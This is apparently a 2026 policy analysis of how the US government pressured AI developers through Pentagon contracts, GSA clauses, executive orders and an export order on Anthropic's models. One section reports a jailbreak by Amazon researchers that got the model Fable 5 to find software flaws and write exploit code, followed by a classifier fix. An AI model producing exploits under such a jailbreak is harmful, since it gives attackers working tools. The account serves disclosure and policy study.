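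Google amended its existing Pentagon contract in late April. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement also states that the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini to monitor Americans on a mass scale, or in autonomous weapons that people don't adequately supervise. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. It must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it controls its own.

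The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the central phrase came from a single anonymous source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) separately confirmed that the deal allows all lawful use. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company still supports a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

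Google also says it provides standard access to its commercial models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned from Google's AI laboratory over the deal, doubts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that API access gives the company any control. He guesses that the Pentagon runs Gemini on isolated servers that send nothing back to Google.

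On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with all three developers and with Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and the start-up Reflection AI. The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, says only that the companies will deploy their products for "lawful operational use". A New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald reports that, according to the Pentagon, the companies accepted "any lawful use".

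| Company | Date in 2026 | Permitted use | Known limits | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Reported February 23 | All lawful use | Unspecified "safety mechanisms" | None |
| OpenAI | February 27, revised March 2 | All lawful purposes | Surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions, largely as law and Pentagon policy define them | Excerpts and redacted papers |
| Google | Late April | Any lawful government purpose | Wording that certain uses "should not" occur | Phrases in news reports |
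| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection AI | May 1 | Lawful operational use | Unknown | None |

Members of Congress may know little more than the public. On July 6 Warren wrote that the Pentagon had told Congress only that the terms permit lawful use, despite earlier requests for details. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether any had received an offer that Anthropic did not.

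None of the xAI or Google papers that The Intercept obtained contains an oversight section like OpenAI's. This is weak evidence that the two companies have no such section, because the government had not yet released the papers for their classified deployments.

### What compliance earned

The clearest gain for the eight companies is that they can now deploy their products at the Pentagon's two classified security levels. They also have one fewer competitor there. Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late April, but according to the BBC, it had stopped by October. OpenAI's engineers may also make the company harder to replace, since the people they help will build their work around its models.

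A Pentagon contract can also give a developer useful information. Biddle found that the July 2025 agreements allowed all four developers to receive test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats in return for advising the Pentagon on its AI strategy. Anthropic had the same arrangement, so the benefit came from being a supplier rather than from accepting the new terms. The companies that accepted those terms presumably kept it.

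There is little public evidence that accepting the terms brought developers extra money. The May announcement gives no contract values, and HigherGov's record of OpenAI's agreement showed almost no increase by the end of March. The Pentagon might pay for classified work through other contracts that the public can't see. Google may also have gained some unclassified use. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reported on April 27 that the Pentagon was adding two newer Gemini models to its AI portal. But Gemini was already available on unclassified systems, so this could have been a routine upgrade.

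Evidence that accepting the terms improved a developer's standing with the administration is harder to find. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and asked it to try to settle the dispute, but Hegseth signed the designations on March 3. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic and still got a classified agreement in May, so the Pentagon did not require its suppliers to take its side in the lawsuit.

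The companies may have gained most by avoiding Anthropic's treatment. The government's measures threatened Anthropic with losses far larger than its Pentagon contract, and a developer that signed had much less reason to fear similar measures. This is an inference, since there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI or Google with a designation.

### Why suppliers find it hard to refuse together

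Suppose two developers compete for classified work that earns $100 million in profit a year. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would cost a developer $30 million in lost staff and users and damage to things it cares about. If both refuse, the Pentagon agrees to their limits and splits the work between them. If only one accepts, it gets all the work.

| | Developer B refuses | Developer B accepts |
|---|---|---|
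| **Developer A refuses** | A gets $50 million, B gets $50 million | A gets nothing, B gets $70 million |
| **Developer A accepts** | A gets $70 million, B gets nothing | A gets $20 million, B gets $20 million |

A is $20 million better off accepting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both accept and get $20 million each, although they would have got $50 million each if both had refused.

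A developer would refuse regardless of its rival's choice if accepting cost it more than $50 million. Anthropic behaved like a company in that position. A developer that loses nothing by accepting will always accept, and one such company is enough to prevent a united refusal. Altman told employees he assumed xAI would be that company and would effectively say, "We'll do whatever you want."

The table leaves out the business a developer might gain by refusing and the punishment it might face from the government. If a developer that refused alone won $60 million of business from sympathetic customers, it would do better than by accepting. If it instead faced an expected loss of $40 million from government punishment, refusing alone would be much worse than the table shows. Refusing together would give developers some protection, because a government that excluded every leading developer would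 have no leading model to use.

xAI had already signed by February 27, so the developers could no longer all refuse together. But the Pentagon still wanted a stronger replacement for Claude. Axios reported on February 23 that it was unclear whether xAI could fully replace Anthropic. The Pentagon had reopened talks with OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", although one source said the two sides were "not close". They agreed four days later, but OpenAI announced the deal only after Hegseth had announced the designation, so the public record doesn't show whether he was counting on the deal.

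Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get better terms, which the table does not account for. When OpenAI signed, the Pentagon was about to lose its only frontier model on classified networks. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon had agreements with two other developers, and Google accepted a duty to adjust its safety settings. Bargaining theory would predict this difference, because a buyer with more alternatives has less need to make concessions. But Google may have asked for less, and xAI signed before either of them without getting any publicly known limits.

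A joint refusal might also have failed. The Pentagon could have kept using its installed copies of Claude for a while, turned to Grok and open-weight models, or tried to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway, but thinks Google could have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown its independence earlier. That coalition would have left the Pentagon with weaker models and raised its replacement cost, though perhaps not enough to make it give way. Antitrust law could also make it risky for competitors to agree on the terms they offer a customer.

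OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. If all suppliers had the same limits, none could win work by accepting fewer. The Pentagon instead seems to have used the new agreements to pressure Anthropic. Warren's letter quotes a New York Times report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, but Anthropic did not drop them.

### Whether staff and users changed the terms

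Users seem to have had the most effect. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*, the research firm Sensor Tower found that people uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as on the previous day. That figure doesn't show how many users left or how many later returned. But only about 417,000 subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $100 million a year, which is the most that OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon could pay annually on average. OpenAI announced the surveillance revision within three days of its deal.

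Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had also signed a letter backing Anthropic, so the two kinds of pressure are difficult to separate. OpenAI also made itself easier to criticize by publishing part of its contract. Google published nothing and, according to Turner, did not announce its deal internally.

Google's employees began protesting before their company signed. Around the end of February, about 250 of them petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed the limits Anthropic was defending. Dean and other AI workers at Google and OpenAI then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Eighteen of the signers worked at Google DeepMind, and Turner had recruited eight of them. In April, more than 560 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. News that Google had signed came out within a day.

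The brief made some officials more wary of Google. Turner quotes a March 18 New York Times report in which people familiar with the talks said officials remembered Google's departure from Project Maven and feared it might leave again. Their wariness may have delayed the deal. It could also have made the Pentagon more determined to deny Google a veto, in which case the protest worked against the employees' aims. No public evidence shows whether it had either effect.

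Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal to give Google's leaders specific terms to bargain for. It would have required human control over each use of force, banned AI profiling of people not already under investigation, and had an internal board review defense contracts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, referred him to senior policy staff, but Turner never learned whether they evaluated the proposal. He resigned after the deal and knew of only one other person who left over it, a director of Android security.

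None of this produced a binding limit that the public can see. Turner blames senior researchers who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons but did not threaten to quit. He infers that Dean never made such a threat partly because the contract is weak, but Dean could have made one privately and failed. Still, a few hundred signatures and two known resignations hurt Google much less than the 2018 protest did.

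Google did turn down one military project that year. In February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Records seen by Bloomberg show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, but the official reason was a lack of "resourcing", so ethics may not have been the only concern. Google can still turn down a contest whose purpose is obvious from the start, but under an agreement that covers every lawful use, it may never learn that someone is using Gemini for something it would have refused.

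### Whether the companies gave in or already agreed

A respectable argument for accepting "any lawful use" is that voters can remove an elected government and courts can restrain it, while hardly anyone can remove the head of an AI company. Altman told OpenAI's employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and the company said AI developers needed to work closely with the democratic process.

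Google had also moved toward accepting the Pentagon's terms before the ultimatum to Anthropic. In 2025 it dropped its pledge not to work on weapons, and by February 2026 it had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses of its models on unclassified systems. Hassabis said the company had changed its position because the world had become more dangerous and Google needed to work with governments.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI and Google wanted more than they got. OpenAI negotiated limits on surveillance and weapons, which it would have had no reason to do if it were content to let the government decide. At Google, Turner says senior managers assured him that the company's leaders would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. His account is one-sided, and the managers may have been guessing, but it suggests that Google had not yet decided in March.

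xAI fits the idea of prior agreement best, since it signed before the ultimatum and without any known objection, though it did not explain its reasons. OpenAI seems to have accepted that the government should decide while still trying to keep some control through its technology. Google is the hardest to judge, because it had gradually been giving up its restrictions and then signed after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

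In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher, speculated that Google had dropped its weapons pledge because it worried about how the administration would treat it, though he said he had no inside information. If he was right, Google was responding mainly to the government's sovereign power. The Pentagon would have needed very little leverage to get Google and OpenAI to sign if they already believed that governments should decide how to use AI within the law.

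## Standard AI clauses for all US federal agencies

In March 2026 GSA, the federal purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause that would have let agencies use the AI they bought for any lawful purpose. GSA dropped that term in June after sellers objected. The clause that took effect on October 19 deals mostly with data and suppliers, and requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. A developer can comply by supplying a separate government version, so the clause gives agencies little influence over the models everyone else uses.

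### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and express uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

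The order governs agencies' purchases, and a developer that doesn't sell to them can ignore it. A large company could also decide to buy only models it considered neutral, so the government's leverage here is mainly that of a buyer.

The White House budget office issued guidance on the order that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Developers already write most of these for their other customers. An agency that wants more can ask about bias tests, content filters, training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. It should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

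Agencies must write the requirements so that they can terminate a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation; a biased answer alone is not enough. Agencies must also make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment". This worries sellers because of the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies for knowingly making false claims for government money. The Act makes it risky to sign a promise that is hard to verify, as with the price certificate for the Gulf War radios. Private customers have no such law to back their contracts. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects to liability under the Act in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026).

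The guidance has several gaps. It exempts national security systems. Agencies are to update existing contracts before extending them, but only where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it. Lawfare criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

### GSA's March draft

GSA published its draft clause on March 6, 2026, a week after it removed Claude from its catalogue. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may have influenced the text, but the clause is dated February, so GSA had probably started work on it earlier. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that GSA gave industry two weeks to comment and planned to add the clause to every new and existing contract in the Multiple Award Schedule.

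GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies an irrevocable license to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the term the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic. It also said that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's policies. But it would not have required sellers to retrain a model or alter its weights.

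Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reads the ban on refusals as covering filters and other guardrails that act while a model is answering. On that reading, a developer would have had to remove some filters for government users but could have kept refusals it trained into the model. The appeals court later worried about trained refusals of this kind in Claude. An agency and a seller could also have agreed to change the license for a particular order, but not the rules on political neutrality.

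Under the draft, the government would have owned everything its staff entered into a model, everything the model produced, and any customization done for the government. Sellers could not have used the inputs or outputs to train or improve their models. They could have used only American AI, with no components developed or controlled by foreign companies. A contractor would have been responsible for any company whose AI it used, including a developer that had not signed the contract.

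### What changed after comments

GSA issued a much narrower draft on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft pulled back from the "any lawful" license and gave sellers notice and a chance to fix problems before termination. EPIC (2026), which had commented on the first draft with other civil liberties groups, welcomed the removal of the rule on producing outputs for all lawful purposes.

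More than 75 further comments followed. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to put it into the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The terms could still change, because GSA has yet to hold the formal rulemaking, with another round of comments.

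| Subject | March draft | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | Dropped in June |
| Foreign AI | Banned | June: a preference for American companies and limits on foreign control |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles | October: "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Cost of removing a model that breaks the rules | Seller pays reasonable costs | October: capped at 25% of the affected order |
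| Suspending use | Until the seller fixes the problem | October: at any time |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for all AI suppliers | October: requirements pass down only to subcontractors handling government data |

Most of these changes favored sellers, but the government's right to suspend a model became stronger, and it may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) notes that sellers must provide documents tied to the unbiased AI principles on request, even though the clause no longer lists those principles. Tillipman, whom the title quotes, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and in contracts. GSA could not drop the requirement completely because the president's order still binds agencies.

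Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to the makers of fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public. This exception doesn't cover models for which only the weights are public.

### How sellers responded

Sellers objected most to being held responsible for models they didn't control. BSA says contractors generally have "no contractual leverage over LLM Developers". For instance, a company that sells project-management software may build in a frontier model on the developer's standard terms. If GSA requires the developer's cooperation, the company has to ask for it, even though it may be one of the developer's smaller customers. This weakens the government's leverage over developers when it buys their models through other companies. The budget office had recognized a similar problem, telling agencies that what they could learn from a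 reseller would depend on the developer's willingness to help.

BSA therefore asked GSA to apply the clause only to developers and to exempt commercial products that contain a language model. OpenAI belongs to BSA, but most other members mainly sell business software, so the proposal would have shifted the burden from most members to a few. Nvidia wanted obligations to "follow the data, not the model’s authorship", which would protect companies that publish open models but never handle government data. Sellers agreed that the clause was too demanding but disagreed about who should bear the remaining obligations. GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach in the final version.

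Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to issue a government-wide one. Companies also warned that they might have to sell to agencies outside GSA, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) had told GSA in the spring that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market altogether. In June, three Republican senators objected to making contractors liable for their AI subcontractors.

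These warnings came from companies and associations that wanted looser terms, and the two developers with the largest new civilian deals kept selling. OpenAI agreed to new terms while the clause was pending (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Anthropic expanded its agreement on October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, according to Wilkinson. Either company could have left during those negotiations, but their decisions to stay are only modest evidence that they accept the clause, because a contracting officer may not have added it to their contracts yet.

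### Whether any developer changed its general model

The clearest effect of the order and the clause is more paperwork for vendors, who must hand over documents, report certain changes within seven days and keep records about their subcontractors. Neither the budget office's guidance nor GSA's clause requires the model agencies buy to be the same one other customers use.

The final clause requires sellers to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to favor accuracy and objectivity. Most developers would say they already do this, since businesses also want accurate answers. If a developer made its general model more politically neutral after July 2025, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the order was the reason. The comments on the clause don't mention such a change, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because companies wrote them to argue about contract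 terms.

Separate government versions already exist. The Pentagon's version of Claude predates the order by four months, and civilian agencies can buy Claude for Government. A developer can also make a version for one customer without training a new model, by writing different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) or adjusting the filters that check the model's answers. The budget office's guidance lists customizable instructions of this kind among the features agencies may ask about.

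If a developer builds a separate version of its model for the government, it can meet the government's demands without changing what other customers get, which limits the government's influence. For example, if agencies insist on a more neutral model, the change may reach only federal employees.

Laws that cover a whole market are harder to satisfy this way. BSA says companies generally design commercial AI products to comply with several countries' laws at once, so they can sell one product in all of them. A regulator can put all of a company's sales in a country at risk, while a federal buyer using only its purchasing power can withhold only its own orders.

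### When two versions cost too much

Sellers still complained about the cost of separate versions. The June draft required 30 days' written notice before any material change to a service. BSA argued that cloud products change too often for this, so sellers would in effect have to build a special version for the government. Such versions tend to get updates less often, and a 30-day wait could delay urgent security fixes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* warned that "federal-only product forks" would reduce the number of suppliers.

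A developer facing a costly demand can build a second version, change its general model or stop selling to the government. It will change the general model only if that is the cheapest choice:

*cost of changing the general model < cost of a second version*

*cost of changing the general model < profit on government sales*

Suppose a developer earns $25 billion in profit a year, including $50 million from civilian agencies. Changing its general model to meet the clauses would drive away customers who provide 0.5% of its profit, or $125 million. If a second version for agencies needs only new instructions and some testing, costing $5 million a year, the developer will build one and keep $45 million of the profit from agencies.

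Now suppose the government's demand requires separate training and testing at $15 million per release, with four releases a year. The second version would cost $60 million a year, which is more than the agencies' business is worth, and changing the general model would cost even more, so the developer would stop selling to the agencies.

If agencies bought ten times as much, the developer would earn $500 million in profit from them. It would then pay $60 million for a second version and leave its general model unchanged. The most it would give up to change the general model would therefore rise only from $50 million to $60 million. Larger orders can keep a seller in the market, but they do little to change the model everyone uses if the seller can afford a second version.

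Smaller software companies have a harder choice, because they must spread similar fixed costs over fewer sales. Many could not make a second version of the model, since they don't control its training. A demanding clause could therefore leave agencies more dependent on a few large developers.

### One rule for every seller or pressure on one

A standard clause removes one reason for AI developers to resist burdensome terms, which is that a company accepting them alone may fall behind its rivals. If every seller must accept the same terms, none gains an advantage with agencies by refusing.

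A standard clause also prevents the government from playing sellers off against each other, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's rivals, because no company gains by accepting first. Sellers could openly oppose the clause through their trade associations, which would carry less legal risk than privately agreeing to refuse it.

By May 2026 the Pentagon had secured the right to any lawful use from eight companies, while GSA asked for a similar right in March and dropped the request 103 days later. Other differences between the two may explain much of the different outcomes. The Pentagon could offer access to classified work, and it had just punished a company for refusing. Civilian agencies also have less need for a model that never turns down a request, so GSA may have decided that the term was not worth pursuing.

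If several sellers might refuse a common clause, a threat to exclude them all is hard to believe. The clause is probably more effective for getting documents and better protection of government data, which most sellers can provide at a modest cost, than for getting changes that they would all resist.

Agencies could again put pressure on individual companies through enforcement. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks that the final version leaves less room for political abuse than earlier drafts, but that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". An agency could decide that one company's answers were not objective enough and suspend its model while continuing to buy from the others. That company would face the same threat of replacement that Anthropic did.

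## The 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and other government powers

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic took both offline for every customer that day, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. The order involved no government purchase, but it got Anthropic to change a product sold around the world. There is no public evidence that the government's procurement clauses have ever had that effect.

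### What set off the order

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

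Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells rival models, reportedly took its findings to the White House. Roytburg found that analysts disagreed about whether Amazon was worried about security or glad to see a competitor have trouble.

Officials also asked Anthropic to voluntarily pull Fable 5 off the market, but Dario Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

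The order left Anthropic no such choice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign national access, including foreign nationals living in the US and its own foreign employees. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

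Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding but said the company would comply. Deliberately breaking US export law is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic could not simply refuse the order the way it had refused the Pentagon's contract term.

### The objections

Dozens of security executives signed a letter arguing that any model able to write secure code can also find flaws in code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said companies used the same models to protect their own software, so the order hurt defenders as well as attackers. He said the normal response to a jailbreak was to tell the developer and let it fix the problem.

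Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and reported that every one, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a product to defend, but researchers with access to those models could check this claim. The government's worry was still reasonable, because Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, and a minor jailbreak might lead to a more serious one. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" a problem that was "easily resolved". Anthropic fixed this jailbreak within three weeks, which gives his claim some support.

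Lawyers doubted that using a model counts as an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". But someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions in which the Commerce Department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

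The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model by training another on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on deemed exports exempt finished software even though users could reverse engineer it. The order was also much broader than its stated reason. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

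An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The government lifted the order a week later, probably before a court could decide whether it was lawful. A developer that receives a similar order will therefore face the same choice between obeying and risking prosecution.

### How access returned and what Anthropic conceded

Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown to negotiate with Lutnick. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei kept a low profile in the talks, which reduced friction. On June 26 the government let a group of approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls.

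Anthropic's most concrete concession was a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary coding, so the product became slightly less useful for paying customers everywhere. A federal purchasing clause could instead have led Anthropic to make a separate version for agencies.

Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

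Some of this was not much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. The company had worked with the government on testing models before release for nearly two years, and it says the law should let officials block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. The order probably expanded cooperation the company already wanted, but on terms it liked less.

None of the published terms concerns the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and continued to fight in court against its exclusion from military contracts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic Export Controls Directive* notes speculation that the government had singled the company out because of that dispute. Pete Hegseth encouraged the speculation by posting that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to remove Anthropic. But if officials wanted to use the order to win the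 contract dispute, they gave up their best opportunity when they lifted it.

### What 19 days offline cost

Anthropic has not published a revenue figure for the outage. Its total sales were running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. Most of that was not at risk, because the order did not cover the company's older models.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives the price of Fable 5 as $50 per million tokens of output, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Opus models. The table assumes that every Fable 5 customer switched to Opus and used the same amount, and so paid half as much. The shares of sales are invented, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

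| Share of sales Fable 5 would have had | Sales lost in 19 days |
|---|---|
| 5% | $60 million |
| 10% | $120 million |
| 20% | $240 million |

Anthropic could have received at most $100 million a year from its Pentagon agreement. If Fable 5 would have brought in just over 8% of sales, the order cost Anthropic more in 19 days than losing that agreement would have in a year. The actual loss could be lower, since some customers pay a flat subscription and others may have only postponed work, or higher if customers moved to a competitor.

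Revenue figures can't show how the order affected Anthropic, because nobody knows what sales would have been without it. Third-quarter sales reached $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, left its central revenue forecast for May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion. It lowered its estimate of the chance of a share offering by that month from 88% to 78%, though the offering went ahead in November. It also expected most of the damage to reverse if the government lifted the order.

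A longer order would have cost Anthropic far more. Suppose Fable 5 had grown to 30% of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, and the government then blocked it for six months. If customers again switched to a model at half the price, Anthropic would lose about $5 billion in sales and, at its 44% margin, $2.2 billion in profit. Even a 2% chance of such an order would mean an expected loss of $44 million, the most profit the Pentagon agreement could bring in a year.

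### The Defense Production Act

In his February ultimatum, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defense and to fill them before other customers' orders. In March 2020 Trump used it to order ventilators from General Motors, which was already preparing to make them. The government still pays for what it orders, but a company that willfully refuses commits a crime.

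The Act can make a company sell, but it is less clear that it can dictate the terms. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may generally reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or wants something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms. The government could have replied that usage limits differ from price and payment terms, and that it wanted the same model Anthropic already sold. No court has settled this, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat.

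Amodei called Hegseth's threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. They make more sense as bargaining. The designation would punish Anthropic for refusing, while the Act would limit what the Pentagon lost if the company withdrew. This is the clearest case of the government threatening to use a sovereign power to get better contract terms from an AI developer.

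In a 2023 order, President Biden also used the Act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government, whether or not they sold it anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Other things developers need from the government

Security clearances are designed to depend on purchases. A company can't apply for its own facility clearance; an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires one. A developer that leaves classified work may lose its clearance and have to repeat the vetting later. But losing the clearance would affect only its classified business, which is a small part of any frontier developer's revenue.

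Developers want different things from chip export policy. OpenAI is involved in a large data center project in the United Arab Emirates and needs the U.S. government to let American chips go there. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls on chips for China. The administration has been willing to bargain over export licenses. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for permission to sell them. However, there is no public evidence that officials have linked a chip license to the terms on which an agency buys AI.

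Data centers also need permits and a lot of electricity. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. A threat to delay one company's project would be serious, but utilities and local governments control many of the approvals. No developer has publicly said that an agency held up a permit to get a better contract.

Overriding state AI laws is a poor way for the federal government to reward an individual supplier, because every developer would benefit, including one that has refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and Google have asked for one national standard, and in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Anthropic may not want those challenges to succeed. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company endorsed SB 53, a California AI safety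 law that took effect this year.

Investigations are easier to aim at a single company, but selling to the government hasn't protected developers from them. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Google's parent company, OpenAI, xAI and several others about how their chatbots affect children. All three developers had received Pentagon agreements that June or July.

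### How developers seek goodwill

Developers have put money and effort into good relations with the administration, often spending more than their government contracts paid. On Trump's second day in office, Sam Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centers. Altman and Google had each given $1 million to the inauguration fund. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife personally gave $25 million to a political committee that supports Trump, more than 12 times what the Pentagon had obligated under its first agreement with OpenAI by March 2026.

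Direct lobbying is much cheaper. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on it in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000, according to federal disclosures. These totals cover everything the companies lobbied about, so they don't show how much either cared about government contracts.

Anthropic has also spent money opposing the administration's policy. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards, while the White House was trying to limit state regulation. A company trying above all to please the president would probably have kept the money or given it to someone else. After the export order, Anthropic offered staff and computing power for government research, a more conventional way to win goodwill.

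### What Anthropic told investors about politics

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). Axios read the filing as saying the company had no plans to change its behavior (cited in Political Wire, *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*, 2026). Anthropic also discloses the June order in the filing and warns that something similar could happen again (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

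Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks another order is. Comparing them with the warnings from SpaceX, which owns xAI, is more useful. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that SpaceX called strong relationships with US agencies critical to its business and worried about losing their contracts. Anthropic's warning extends to commercial customers and partners, and the company gets less than 1% of its annual revenue from government agencies. That figure is hard to reconcile with Bove's description of a company that "still relies heavily on federal contracts".

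### Do larger stakes explain why companies accept small contracts?

A company with billions in revenue wouldn't accept terms it dislikes just for a contract worth a few million dollars, so perhaps developers fear what else the government could do to them. Bove thinks Anthropic had this motive after the June order, since open hostility with the administration could have disrupted its share offering. Altman said OpenAI had rushed its February deal with the Pentagon to de-escalate the dispute, although he also thought the terms were good.

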